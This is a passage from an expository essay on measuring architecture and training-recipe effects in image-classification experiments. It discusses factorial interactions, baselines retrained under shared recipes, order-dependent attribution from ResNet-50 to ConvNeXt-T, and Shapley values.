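The loss has almost the same effect in both rows. Its share of the total variation falls by almost two thirds because the wider range of learning rates adds to that total. A paper that tested a learning rate of 0.002 could report that the learning rate matters about five times as much as the loss, while one that tested 0.003 would report that the two matter equally.

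Okada and Hoshino (2016), in *Researchers' choice of the number and range of levels in experiments*, derived a formula for this dependence. For a single factor with *k* levels whose means are evenly spaced,

$$\eta^2 = \frac{d^2(k+1)}{12(k-1) + d^2(k+1)},$$

where *d* is the difference between the highest and lowest means, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. With two levels and *d* = 0.3, eta squared is 2.2%. Doubling the range raises it to 8.3%. Keeping the original range but using five levels instead of two cuts it to about half, since the extra levels lie in the middle and add little variation.

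An effect in percentage points is easier to apply to other studies, provided that the report also names the levels, for example 0.94 pp for raising the learning rate from 0.003 to 0.005. Even then, the estimate doesn't apply outside that range. With binary cross-entropy and repeated augmentation, a further increase to 0.008 lowered accuracy from 79.85% to 79.63%. Two levels can only define a straight line, so an experimenter who suspects a peak needs to test at least three.

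## ResNet-50 and DeiT-S under each other's training recipe

All eight of those runs used the same architecture. In another experiment, Wightman and colleagues trained both ResNet-50 and DeiT-S with each of two recipes, and which network did better depended on the recipe.

One of the networks is again ResNet-50, a convolutional network that slides small filters across the picture, so each layer combines information from neighbouring positions. The other is DeiT-S, a small vision transformer that uses attention, which lets every patch of the picture use information from every other patch from the first layer on. The two are close in size. ResNet-50 has 25.6 million parameters and performs 4.1 billion operations per picture, while DeiT-S has 22.0 million parameters and performs 4.6 billion. They differ more in speed, with ResNet-50 processing about 2,540 pictures per second on a V100 GPU and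 DeiT-S about 1,760.

### The four runs

Wightman and colleagues looked for the recipe that gave each network its highest accuracy on the ImageNet validation set, using 300 epochs and the same batch size for both. They chose A2 for ResNet-50 and a recipe they call T2 for DeiT-S. T2 raised DeiT-S's accuracy to 80.4%, from 79.8% in the paper that introduced the network. Wightman and colleagues also trained each network with the other's recipe.

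| | A2 | T2 | Change from A2 to T2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.2% | −0.7 pp |
| DeiT-S | 79.6% | 80.4% | +0.8 pp |
| Lead of DeiT-S | −0.3 pp | +1.2 pp | |

The effects follow from the last row and the last column:

$$E_{\text{architecture}} = \frac{-0.3 + 1.2}{2} = 0.45, \qquad E_{\text{recipe}} = \frac{-0.7 + 0.8}{2} = 0.05,$$

$$E_{\text{interaction}} = \frac{1.2 - (-0.3)}{2} = 0.75\ \text{pp}.$$

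The interaction accounts for 73% of the variation among the four runs, the architecture for 26% and the recipe for 0.3%.

Neither main effect describes these results well. The wrong recipe lowers either network's accuracy by 0.7 or 0.8 pp, but these losses nearly cancel in the recipe effect, which is only 0.05 pp. The architecture effect is about half a point in favor of DeiT-S, but the difference isn't that size under either recipe. A model with main effects only would miss every cell by 0.375 pp, half the interaction.

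This is a crossover interaction, in which a factor's effect changes sign. In the ResNet-50 grid, each component helped in every setting, and the interactions changed only the size of the benefit. Putting the results on another scale, such as the logarithm of the error rate, can remove that kind of interaction but not a crossover, because rescaling doesn't change which of two results is better.

Each cell has only one run. If every cell has the seed noise of 0.10 pp measured for ResNet-50 under A2, the standard error of each effect is also 0.10 pp, so the interaction is far too large to be chance unless DeiT-S is much noisier. The reversal in ranking is less certain, because ResNet-50's 79.9% comes from seed 0, which scored above the 100-seed mean of 79.72%, and that mean is only about 0.1 pp above the single DeiT-S run. T2 clearly lowers ResNet-50's accuracy, but the two networks may be equally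 good under A2.

Tuning also makes the interaction look larger than it is. Wightman and colleagues chose both recipes by their accuracy on the same validation images used for the results in the table. This probably raises the measured accuracy in the two cells where a network has its own recipe, and both cells count positively towards the interaction. Such selection can also change rankings. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), tuning on the test set instead of validation data changed the rank of 18 of 40 models.

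### The same networks on ImageNet-V2

ImageNet-V2, the smaller test set, played no part in the tuning. Here the same four networks scored as follows.

| | A2 | T2 | Change from A2 to T2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.9% | 67.9% | 0.0 pp |
| DeiT-S | 68.1% | 69.2% | +1.1 pp |
| Lead of DeiT-S | +0.2 pp | +1.3 pp | |

The architecture effect is now 0.75 pp, the recipe effect 0.55 pp and the interaction 0.55 pp. The crossover is gone, since DeiT-S leads under both recipes. T2 is at least as good as A2 for both networks, so someone who had seen only these numbers would choose DeiT-S and T2.

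ResNet-50's higher validation accuracy with A2 may partly reflect overfitting to the validation images, but the smaller ImageNet-V2 test set also gives noisier results. Its standard deviation between seeds is 0.23 pp, so the standard error is 0.23 pp for each effect and 0.33 pp for a difference between two single runs. A true loss of 0.7 pp could therefore appear as no loss, though this is unlikely. DeiT-S's 0.2 pp lead under A2 is well within the noise, as Wightman and colleagues point out.

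### What happens to published gains when the baseline is retrained

Instead of training each network with each recipe, most researchers train the new network with a current recipe and copy the baseline's score from an older paper. Wightman and colleagues retrained many well-known architectures with their three ResNet-50 recipes. A1 runs for 600 epochs, A2 for 300, and A3 for 100 on smaller images. Their results let us compare the published leads over ResNet-50 with the leads under a shared recipe.

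| Lead over ResNet-50 (pp) | Published scores | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50-D | +3.2 | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 | +1.5 | +0.1 | +0.6 | +1.1 |
| SE-ResNet-50 | +0.6 | −0.4 | +0.3 | −1.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | +1.0 | −3.4 | −3.0 | −5.1 |
| DeiT-S | +3.7 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −4.3 |

(The A2 column uses 79.8% for ResNet-50, as the paper's own comparison does.)

ResNet-50-D changes how the network reduces resolution between stages. Its published accuracy is 79.3%, against 76.1% for the standard ResNet-50. Under A1 the scores are 80.7% and 80.4%, so about nine tenths of the lead disappears. SE-ResNet-50 adds small modules that strengthen or weaken each channel. Its published lead of 0.6 pp becomes a deficit of 0.4 pp under A1. These are single runs, and A1's seed noise is 0.14 pp, so the difference between two runs has a standard error of about 0.2 pp. ResNet-50-D's remaining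 0.3 pp lead may be noise, and SE-ResNet-50's deficit is borderline.

ResNeXt-50, which splits its convolutions into parallel groups, leads ResNet-50 by 1.5 pp in published scores. Both scores come from torchvision, the PyTorch project's model library, so unequal recipes are a less likely explanation here, yet the lead shrinks to 0.1 pp under A1. Perhaps that long recipe helps the older ResNet-50 more, which would be another interaction.

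All three recipes were made for ResNet-50, which could explain some of the reversals. It can't explain the reversal for EfficientNet-B0, which scores 77.1% with its original recipe and 77.0% with A1. The higher score is still 3.3 percentage points below ResNet-50's under A1. EfficientNet-B0 has about a fifth of ResNet-50's parameters, but its published lead in accuracy existed only because the ResNet-50 baseline was old.

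Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2024), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, also criticise comparisons of ResNets with vision transformers because the transformers usually get the more advanced training recipe. They avoid the problem by comparing ConvNeXt-B, a modernised convolutional network, with a transformer of the same accuracy (85.5% each) and examining other differences, such as the kinds of mistakes they make. Matching accuracy is a good way to study behaviour, but it can't show which architecture is more accurate.

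Unequal recipes remain common. *Slimmable ConvNeXt* (2026) compares a convolutional network that scored 82.8% after 600 epochs with a transformer that scored 1.2 pp lower after 1,100 epochs in total. The transformer's longer training is unlikely to explain its lower score, but other differences between the recipes could. In *ViT-5* (2026), a transformer with updated components reaches 86.0%, against 85.5% for the best earlier convolution-based model. That lead is smaller than the change from swapping A2 and T2 on either network.

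Automated searches can make the imbalance worse. According to *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks* (2026), AI agents that search for training recipes compare the best of many short trials with a published starting recipe. Only the new recipe then benefits from further tuning.

### Three ideas of a fair comparison

Researchers agree that copying old scores is bad practice, but not on what should replace it. Some want one recipe for all architectures, some the best recipe for each, and some an equal tuning budget for each. These proposals measure different quantities. Write $f(a, t)$ for the average accuracy of architecture *a* with recipe *t*. For two architectures *a* and *b*, the differences are

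$$\text{shared recipe:}\quad f(b, t) - f(a, t),$$

$$\text{best recipe for each:}\quad f(b, t^*_b) - f(a, t^*_a),$$

$$\text{equal budget:}\quad f(b, t^B_b) - f(a, t^B_a).$$

Here $t^*_a$ is the best possible recipe for *a*, and $t^B_a$ is the best one that a search with budget *B* finds. In the ImageNet grid, the difference is −0.3 pp when both networks use A2, +1.2 pp when both use T2, and 80.4 − 79.9 = +0.5 pp when each uses its own recipe.

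When networks share a training recipe, only the architecture changes, so it must cause any difference larger than noise. *OliveGemma* (2026), a study of food recognition, gives this reason for training its four convolutional baselines identically. In 2021, Bai and colleagues trained DeiT-S and ResNet-50 with the same optimiser, augmentation and other settings, as *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) recounts. The advantage that earlier work had claimed for the transformer against adversarial attacks (small changes to a picture designed to fool a network) disappeared, but its advantage on unusual kinds of pictures remained.

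Researchers usually develop a training recipe for a particular architecture. *Unifying Convolution and Attention via Convolutional Nearest Neighbors* (2025) trains models based on convolution and on attention under one recipe, but takes it from Swin, a transformer. Settings that suit one network can limit another's accuracy, even within the same family. The accuracy of ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, rises from 81.8% to 82.4% when more regularisation is added to the A2 recipe.

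Networks trained under a common recipe can also differ in their earlier training. The networks in *OliveGemma* start from ImageNet weights and keep most of them frozen, so the common protocol covers only the last stage of training. Published weights were trained in very different ways. For example, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) lists a ResNet-50 trained for 600 epochs with the LAMB optimiser and a ConvNeXt-Tiny trained for 300 with AdamW.

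Comparing networks under a shared recipe is useful to someone who already has a training pipeline and wants to know what happens if they replace only the network.

Wightman and colleagues consider it ideal to train each architecture with its own best recipe, and this is the right comparison for finding out which architecture can reach the highest accuracy. Nobody would deliberately train DeiT-S with a recipe that lowers its accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, so a result from that recipe is weak evidence of what DeiT-S can achieve. Identical settings also don't necessarily treat two networks equally, because the same learning rate can be too high for one and too low for the other.

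They add that it isn't realistic, because nobody knows the best recipe, only the best one so far. In *Stimulative Training++*, Ye, He and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-50 together with randomly chosen parts of itself. With its structure unchanged, the network reached 80.5%, or 81.0% with one more augmentation method. DeiT-S reached 80.4% with T2, but the comparison doesn't include DeiT-S trained with the new method. A ranking by best known recipes can therefore change whenever someone finds a better recipe for one of the networks.

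This comparison also confounds architecture with recipe. The 0.5 pp lead is the sum of the two main effects, 0.45 + 0.05, and the same kind of sum separates any two published models that differ in both. Defenders of the comparison can reasonably count a good recipe as part of what an architecture offers, as long as they don't present the 0.5 pp as the effect of the layers alone.

Giving each network an equal tuning budget turns "the best recipe" into something researchers can carry out and report. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook on systems that learn from rewards, argues that a comparison can be fair with different settings, as long as each algorithm gets "a comparable opportunity to perform well". This kind of comparison is what someone needs if they have a month of computing time and want to know which network will serve them better at the end of it.

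However, the result can depend on how many trials each method gets. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) tested reinforcement-learning algorithms with 200 trials for each combination of algorithm and dataset. On continuous-control tasks, such as moving a simulated robot, the ranking of the algorithms still depended on the number of trials even after scores had begun to level off. The paper suggests 25 to 50 trials as a compromise.

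Even that takes a lot of compute at ImageNet scale. One A2 run of ResNet-50 takes 55 hours on four V100 GPUs, or 220 GPU-hours, so 50 full-length trials would take 11,000 GPU-hours. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), which tuned every method separately on every dataset, used more than 10,000 GPU-hours on the newer A100.

The budget also needs a unit, because an equal number of trials gives large networks more computing time, while equal time gives them fewer trials. Even a limit in seconds can be ambiguous. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) compared three automated machine-learning systems, two of which treated the time budget as a hard limit, while the third used it only to decide whether to continue its loop.

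The A2 and T2 experiment doesn't fully meet this standard. Wightman and colleagues fixed the number of epochs and the batch size, and they report putting significant effort into both recipes, but they don't report how many trials went into each.

Still, their grid makes some of the dispute unnecessary. Tuning the two recipes takes most of the compute, and training each network with the other's recipe then takes only two more runs, roughly 500 GPU-hours. Researchers who have tuned two recipes should normally do these runs, because they can then report both the differences under a shared recipe and the difference when each network uses its own.

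### Recent comparisons with separate tuning

Rehemtulla, Miller and colleagues (2025) studied pretraining for networks that pick out bright new objects, such as supernovae, in telescope images. They compared ConvNeXt-pico, which is convolutional, with MaxViT-tiny, which relies mainly on attention. They tuned each combination of architecture, pretraining and dataset separately, usually with fewer than 60 trials, and then ran it five times with different seeds. They also tuned a small custom convolutional network as the baseline.

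The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for guessing. On the telescope's own images, MaxViT pretrained on galaxy pictures scored highest, up to about 0.025 above the baseline. The pretrained ConvNeXt models matched the baseline. But MaxViT-tiny has 28.5 million parameters and ConvNeXt-pico has 8.5 million, so the result doesn't show that attention is better than convolution. MaxViT also ran about 20 times slower on a CPU. In a related experiment that added other data to the images, one MaxViT result fell below the trend, and Rehemtulla and colleagues suspect that its search was too short or too narrow.

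*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) is a much larger study that includes both ResNet-50 and DeiT-S. It fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks on six small datasets, with 140 minutes of computing time to tune each configuration. It measured accuracy on clean images, on three kinds of adversarial changes and on common faults such as blur. The recipes differed in the loss. Classic adversarial training trains the network to classify altered images correctly, while TRADES trains it to classify clean images correctly and to give similar answers on altered ones.

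The study reports the sum of 30 accuracies, one for each combination of dataset and test condition. Dividing by 30 gives the mean accuracy.

| Fine-tuning | Loss | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S | Lead of DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers, 50 epochs | Classic | 26.3% | 28.0% | +1.7 pp |
| All layers, 50 epochs | TRADES | 29.6% | 22.9% | −6.7 pp |
| All layers, 5 epochs | Classic | 5.2% | 13.0% | +7.8 pp |
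| All layers, 5 epochs | TRADES | 10.9% | 18.0% | +7.1 pp |
| Last layer only, 50 epochs | Classic | 11.6% | 5.7% | −5.9 pp |
| Last layer only, 50 epochs | TRADES | 10.3% | 9.9% | −0.4 pp |

With 50 epochs of training on all layers, the better network again depends on the loss, and the interaction is 4.2 percentage points. DeiT-S wins under both losses with only five epochs, and ResNet-50 wins under both when only the last layer is trained. Evidently, giving the networks an equal tuning budget doesn't produce a single ranking. Each configuration was run once per dataset, so the smaller gaps may be noise. The networks' starting weights also differ, since ResNet-50's come from the A1 recipe.

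TRADES has a setting that balances the two terms of its loss. Classic adversarial training has no equivalent, so the study fixed this setting at 1 to make the comparison fairer. Both losses then had the same settings to tune, but fixing this one may have kept TRADES from reaching its best result.

The study concludes that convolutional networks often perform best. After 50 epochs of training on all layers with TRADES, ConvNeXt-B has a mean accuracy of 66.0%, against 60.2% for Swin-B and 58.7% for EVA02-B, both transformers. But these networks had different pretraining. The ConvNeXt-B was pretrained on ImageNet-22k, which has about 22,000 classes, while Swin-B was pretrained on ImageNet-22k and then on the usual 1,000 classes. A second ConvNeXt-B, with the same two-stage pretraining as Swin-B, reaches only 56.7%, which is 3.5 pp below Swin-B, and with the classic loss it is 5.5 pp below. On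 the study's other measure, which adds up ranks instead of accuracies, the second ConvNeXt-B is very slightly ahead of Swin-B under both losses.

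## From ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt, one change at a time

Training each of two networks with the other's recipe separates the effect of the architecture from that of the recipe, but it still treats each architecture as one unit. Convolutional networks and transformers usually differ in width, number of blocks, activation functions and normalisation layers as well as in attention. Comparing the finished networks confounds the effects of all these differences, however carefully researchers tune the recipes.

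In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) tried to identify the confounding variables for one such pair, ResNet-50 and Swin-T. Swin-T is a transformer that applies attention only within small windows of the image. Like ResNet-50, it works in four stages of decreasing resolution. Researchers usually attributed the accuracy of such networks to attention. Liu and colleagues copied Swin-T's other design choices into ResNet-50 one after another, without adding attention, and named the result ConvNeXt-T.

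### Thirteen changes

They first changed the training recipe to one resembling those of DeiT and Swin. It lengthens training from 90 to 300 epochs, replaces the optimiser with AdamW, and adds several forms of augmentation and regularisation. Every later network on the path uses the same recipe. Each accuracy below is the mean of three seeds on the ImageNet validation set, except in the first and last rows.

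| Network after each change | Accuracy | Gain (pp) | Operations per picture (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, published weights | 76.13% | | 4.09 |
| New training recipe | 78.82% | +2.69 | 4.09 |
| Different number of blocks per stage | 79.36% | +0.54 | 4.53 |
| Patch stem | 79.51% | +0.15 | 4.42 |
| Depthwise convolution | 78.28% | −1.23 | 2.35 |
| Greater width | 80.50% | +2.22 | 5.27 |
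| Inverted bottleneck | 80.64% | +0.14 | 4.64 |
| Depthwise layer moved up | 79.92% | −0.72 | 4.07 |
| 7×7 filters instead of 3×3 | 80.57% | +0.65 | 4.15 |
| GELU instead of ReLU | 80.62% | +0.05 | 4.15 |
| Fewer activation functions | 81.27% | +0.65 | 4.15 |
| Fewer normalisation layers | 81.41% | +0.14 | 4.15 |
| LayerNorm instead of BatchNorm | 81.47% | +0.06 | 4.46 |
| Separate downsampling layers (ConvNeXt-T) | 81.97% | +0.50 | 4.49 |
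| Swin-T, published score | 81.30% | | 4.50 |

ResNet-50 has four stages, each of which repeats a short sequence of layers called a block. Liu and colleagues changed the number of blocks in each stage from (3, 4, 6, 3) to (3, 3, 9, 3) to match Swin-T's proportions. They also replaced the stem, the part of the network that first shrinks the image. ResNet-50's stem is a 7×7 convolution followed by pooling, and they used a layer that cuts the image into separate 4×4 patches instead, as transformers do.

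An ordinary convolution combines neighbouring positions and different channels (the parallel sets of values in a layer) in one operation. A depthwise convolution filters each channel separately and leaves the mixing of channels to other layers, which resembles how attention works. Switching to depthwise convolutions cut the number of operations almost in half and lowered accuracy by 1.23 pp. Liu and colleagues then widened the network from 64 to 96 channels, the same number as in Swin-T, and accuracy rose above its level before the switch.

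ResNet-50's blocks are narrow in the middle, whereas an inverted bottleneck is four times wider in the middle than at its ends, like a transformer's MLP block. Large filters would require a lot of computation in that wide middle, so the next step moved the depthwise layer to the start of the block, where there are fewer channels. Accuracy fell by 0.72 pp, and enlarging the filters to 7×7 then recovered 0.65 pp. Filters of 9×9 and 11×11 brought no further gain.

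The last steps concern single layers. Activation functions such as ReLU and GELU, applied between layers, let a network compute more than weighted sums. Replacing ReLU with GELU made no clear difference, but removing all but one activation function from each block added 0.65 pp and brought the network level with Swin-T. Normalisation layers rescale values to keep training stable. BatchNorm calculates the scale from a whole batch of pictures, and LayerNorm from each picture separately. ResNet-50 reduces the resolution inside the first block of a stage, while ConvNeXt-T uses separate layers between stages.

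### A match for Swin-T without attention

ConvNeXt-T has about as many parameters as Swin-T (28.6 and 28.3 million), performs about as many operations, and scores 0.67 pp higher. A network therefore doesn't need attention to reach Swin-T's accuracy on ImageNet. One example is enough to establish this, regardless of the order in which Liu and colleagues made their changes.

The evidence that ConvNeXt-T is better than Swin-T is weaker. Liu and colleagues took Swin-T's 81.30% from the paper that introduced Swin and did not retrain the network under their own recipe. They also compared options such as filter sizes on the same validation images they used for the final score. The lead shrinks at larger sizes, to 0.1 pp for ConvNeXt-S over Swin-S and 0.3 pp for ConvNeXt-B over Swin-B. Liu and colleagues also built versions of ConvNeXt with a constant resolution, like the original vision transformers,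 and these came within 0.2 pp of the transformers at all three sizes.

The training recipe accounts for part of the apparent gap between the two kinds of network. Swin-T leads the published ResNet-50 by 5.2 pp. Training ResNet-50 with the new recipe, without changing its architecture, reduces that lead by 2.7 pp.

Not every step in the table is a real gain. Pooling the spread between seeds over all the networks on the path gives a standard deviation of 0.094 pp. A step compares two means of three runs each, so its standard error is

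$$0.094 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{3}} \approx 0.08\ \text{pp},$$

and a gain has to reach about 0.16 pp to pass an uncorrected 5% test. Five of the twelve architectural steps fall short: the patch stem, the inverted bottleneck, GELU, the removal of normalisation layers and LayerNorm.

Liu and colleagues followed a similar path from the deeper ResNet-200 to ConvNeXt-B, reporting one accuracy for each step. The recipe added 2.94 pp. The inverted bottleneck added 0.79 pp, compared with 0.14 pp on the smaller network, while the 7×7 filters added only 0.26 pp, compared with 0.65 pp. A step's gain may therefore also depend on the size of the network.

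### Steps that depend on other steps

Some steps combine several changes. In the main text, Liu and colleagues report depthwise convolution and the greater width together, as a rise in accuracy from 79.5% to 80.5%, and note that depthwise convolution lowers accuracy. The appendix lists the two effects separately, as a loss of 1.23 pp from depthwise convolution and a gain of 2.22 pp from the width. The new distribution of blocks also makes the network two blocks deeper and adds 11% to its operations. Training with separate downsampling layers became unstable and failed until Liu and colleagues added normalisation layers wherever the resolution changes, so the final gain of 0.50 pp is the combined effect of both additions.

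Even a step with a single change measures that change only in the network that the earlier steps produced. For example, the 7×7 filters added 0.65 pp to the accuracy of a network that had just lost 0.72 pp because Liu and colleagues moved a layer to prepare for them. Together, the two steps leave accuracy almost unchanged, at 80.57% instead of 80.64%, and save about half a billion operations per picture. No run on the path has large filters with the layer in its old position, so the table doesn't show what they would have added there.

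LayerNorm performs poorly in the original ResNet, according to earlier work that Liu and colleagues cite, but after eleven other changes it did at least as well as BatchNorm. If they had tried it first, they might have rejected it. In *E-ConvNeXt* (2025), a lighter variant of ConvNeXt, BatchNorm did better again, scoring 80.1% against 79.9% for LayerNorm at the same number of operations. Seed noise could explain these small differences.

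The training recipe also interacts with normalisation. For their final models, Liu and colleagues kept a running average of the weights during training and tested the averaged network. They switched averaging off for the step-by-step path from ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt because it severely lowered the accuracy of networks with BatchNorm. The 2.69 pp gain is therefore the effect of the recipe without weight averaging on an unmodified ResNet-50, and the same recipe could raise ConvNeXt-T's accuracy by more or less than that.

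### Two orders give two answers

The model used for the invented grid of layer and recipe also describes two successive changes. It has main effects *A* and *B* and interaction *AB*, and *a* and *b* each equal −1 before their change and +1 after it. If the change in *a* comes first, *b* is still −1, and accuracy rises by *A* − *AB*. The change in *b* then happens with *a* = +1 and adds *B* + *AB*. The opposite order reverses the sign of *AB* in both expressions.

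| Order | Credit for the first factor | Credit for the second factor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First factor, then second | *A* − *AB* | *B* + *AB* | *A* + *B* |
| Second factor, then first | *A* + *AB* | *B* − *AB* | *A* + *B* |
| Average of the two | *A* | *B* | *A* + *B* |

A positive interaction increases the credit given to whichever change comes later, and a negative one reduces it. Each change's credit differs by 2*AB* between the two orders, and its main effect is the average of the two credits.

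Switching from ResNet-50 with recipe A2 to DeiT-S with recipe T2 gains 0.5 pp in total. The four networks that combine these architectures and recipes give two different breakdowns of that gain, depending on which change comes first. A researcher who changes the architecture first would report −0.3 pp for the architecture and +0.8 pp for the recipe. One who changes the recipe first would report −0.7 pp for the recipe and +1.2 pp for the architecture.

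*Representation and Model Contributions on Small Molecular Benchmarks* (Talkhan, Abdelbaky and Omara, 2026) crosses two prediction models with two ways of describing molecules to them, and averages the two steps for each factor "since neither order is more correct". It calls one factor larger in both orders only if the main effects satisfy *A* − *B* > 2|*AB*| in the notation used here. The architecture and recipe effects above differ by 0.40 pp and would have to differ by more than 1.50 pp, so neither is larger in both orders.

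*Concorde* (2025), a paper on predicting processor performance, gives an extreme example. It starts from a powerful processor and shrinks both its cache (fast memory for recently used data) and its load queue (the list of pending memory reads). A large queue compensates for a small cache and vice versa, so the processor slows down badly only when both are small. As a result, the queue appears to matter about nine times as much as the cache if the cache shrinks first, but hardly at all if the queue shrinks first.

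### Averaging over all orders

With *k* changes there are *k*! possible orders, and the same averaging works. The average credit that a change receives over all of them is its Shapley value, an idea from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among the players. Write *v*(*S*) for the accuracy of the network after a set of changes *S*. The Shapley value of change *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\ \text{without}\ i} \frac{|S|!\,(k-|S|-1)!}{k!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

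The bracketed term is the gain from making change *i* when the changes in *S* are already in place. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) explains that the fraction in front is the share of orders in which exactly the changes in *S* come before *i*. There are |*S*|! ways to arrange the changes before *i* and (*k* − |*S*| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it. The Shapley values of all the changes add up to the total gain.

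For two factors, the Shapley value equals the main effect. For three, the Shapley value gives a weight of 1/3 to the gain from adding *i* first, 1/3 to the gain from adding it last, and 1/6 to each of the two gains from adding it second. The main effect gives each of these four gains a weight of 1/4. Interactions between pairs cancel out of both measures, because each member of a pair comes first in half of the orders. A three-way interaction doesn't cancel out of the Shapley values, which divide it equally among its three factors. The difference between the two measures is often small. In the eight-run grid, binary cross-entropy has a Shapley value of 0.82 pp and a main effect of 0.80 pp.

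Computing Shapley values requires the accuracy of every combination, so it takes as many training runs as a full factorial experiment. The thirteen changes between ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T can be combined in 8,192 ways and applied in about 6.2 billion orders. At the 220 GPU-hours of an A2 run, training each combination once would take 1.8 million GPU-hours. Some combinations are impossible, such as moving a depthwise layer in a network that has none, and others might diverge during training.

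Researchers have trained every combination when there were fewer components. *TopoSHAP* (2026) tested six sets of connections along which a network passes information. It trained all 64 subsets in twelve settings with three seeds each, for a total of 2,304 runs. Training one network and switching components off without retraining takes much less compute, but the Shapley values from the two methods correlated only weakly (0.23). Part of the disagreement may come from scoring one method on validation data and the other mostly on test accuracy.

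When each evaluation takes little compute, one can average over a random sample of orders. *Concorde* samples 200 orders of changing the processor settings for each piece of a program. This requires about 143 million performance estimates, which take an hour with its fast predictor and would take about a month with a conventional simulator on a 1,024-core server. *HyperSHAP* (2025) proposes Shapley values for training settings, also to replace the usual practice of switching them from default to tuned values one by one.

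*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) applies the method to the history of ImageNet. It attributes 64.9% of the improvement between AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, and ResNet-50 to better algorithms, and 35.1% to more computing power. These shares come from a formula, fitted to published results, that predicts accuracy from a network's year, computing power and amount of data. Averaging over the six orders removes the dependence on order, but the shares still depend on how accurate the formula is. The formula also uses the year to represent all algorithmic progress, so the 64.9% includes both better architectures and better recipes.

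### Adding to ResNet-200

Bello, Fedus and colleagues tried to separate the effects of architecture and training in *Revisiting ResNets* (2021), a year before ConvNeXt. They started with ResNet-200 and added eight changes to its training, then two to its architecture. Each accuracy is the mean of two runs, measured on the ImageNet validation set.

| Addition | Type | Accuracy | Gain (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
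| Original ResNet-200 | | 79.0% | |
| Smoothly falling learning rate | Training | 79.3% | +0.3 |
| 350 epochs instead of 90 | Training | 78.8% | −0.5 |
| Running average of weights | Training | 79.1% | +0.3 |
| Label smoothing | Training | 80.4% | +1.3 |
| Stochastic depth | Training | 80.6% | +0.2 |
| RandAugment | Training | 81.0% | +0.4 |
| Dropout | Training | 80.7% | −0.3 |
| Lower weight decay | Training | 82.2% | +1.5 |
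| Squeeze-and-Excitation | Architecture | 82.9% | +0.7 |
| ResNet-D | Architecture | 83.4% | +0.5 |

(Label smoothing makes the target labels slightly less certain, stochastic depth skips random layers during training, and RandAugment applies random alterations to the pictures. The architectural changes are those of SE-ResNet-50 and ResNet-50-D.)

The training changes add 3.2 percentage points and the architectural changes add 1.2, so Bello and colleagues conclude that training methods cause three quarters of the improvement. From ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt-T, the training recipe contributes 46% of the total gain. The two results are compatible, since Liu and colleagues changed far more of the architecture, and neither percentage applies to image classifiers in general.

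The three-quarters figure also depends on the order in which the changes were made. Bello and colleagues improved the training first and then measured the effect of the architectural changes. The order probably matters, because when Wightman and colleagues retrained SE-ResNet-50 and ResNet-50, SE-ResNet-50 was more accurate under some training recipes and less accurate under others.

Within the training changes, Bello and colleagues found the dependence themselves. Longer training lowered accuracy because the network overfitted, and it became useful only once they had added regularisation. Dropout also lowered accuracy, and the next step, a lower weight decay, received the largest credit in the table. A separate experiment on ResNet-50, with RandAugment and label smoothing already in place, contains a complete grid for these two changes:

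| | Weight decay 0.0001 | Weight decay 0.00004 |
|---|---|---|
| Without dropout | 82.4% | 82.3% |
| With dropout | 82.2% | 82.7% |

Dropout alone lowers accuracy by 0.2 pp and lower weight decay alone lowers it by 0.1 pp, but together they raise it by 0.3 pp. Dropout therefore adds 0.4 pp if it comes second, and lower weight decay adds 0.5 pp if it comes second. The main effects are 0.1 pp for dropout and 0.2 pp for weight decay, with an interaction of 0.3 pp. Both changes affect regularisation, so more dropout helps an already heavily regularised network only if the weight decay falls. Without any of the other regularisation methods, lowering the weight decay reduced ResNet-50's accuracy by one percentage point.

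Bello and colleagues measured these accuracies on images held out from the training set, so they are not comparable with those in the longer table. The differences should still be roughly comparable, and they raise a doubt about the 1.5 pp. In the same experiment, lowering the weight decay of a ResNet-200 trained with dropout, stochastic depth, label smoothing and RandAugment added only 0.2 pp.

Bello and colleagues also found an interaction between architecture and training length. Widening a ResNet gave a better trade-off between speed and accuracy than deepening it when they trained for 10 epochs, but deepening was clearly better at 350 epochs. A researcher who chose the network's shape using short runs and then lengthened the training would probably have chosen the wrong shape.

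### The case for changing one thing at a time

A sequential path through *k* changes takes only *k* + 1 configurations, or 14 for ConvNeXt-T. It can also be a good way to find a better network, which is a different aim from measuring the effects of its components.

In an MIT lecture, *Experimentation and Robust Design of Engineering Systems*, Frey (2008) quotes two older defences of changing one factor at a time. Milton Friedman and L. J. Savage argued in 1947 that a factorial design uses observations in "regions that may be of no interest", and that someone looking for a maximum should plan each stage using earlier results. In 1973 Cuthbert Daniel added that scientists who learn a good deal from single steps must be studying effects at least three or four times as large as the random error of a trial. Frey also describes a maker of farm equipment that left more than half of its planned experiments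 unfinished, partly because a team had found a good enough solution in the third experiment and moved on.

In *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design* (2003), Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer tested the method on 66 sets of results from 27 published full factorial experiments in engineering. Since every combination had a known result, they could simulate any search. Their adaptive version changes one factor, keeps the change if the result improves, reverses it otherwise, and then moves to the next factor. They compared it with small fractional designs that had about the same number of runs. For those designs, they used each factor's estimated main effect to choose its better level.

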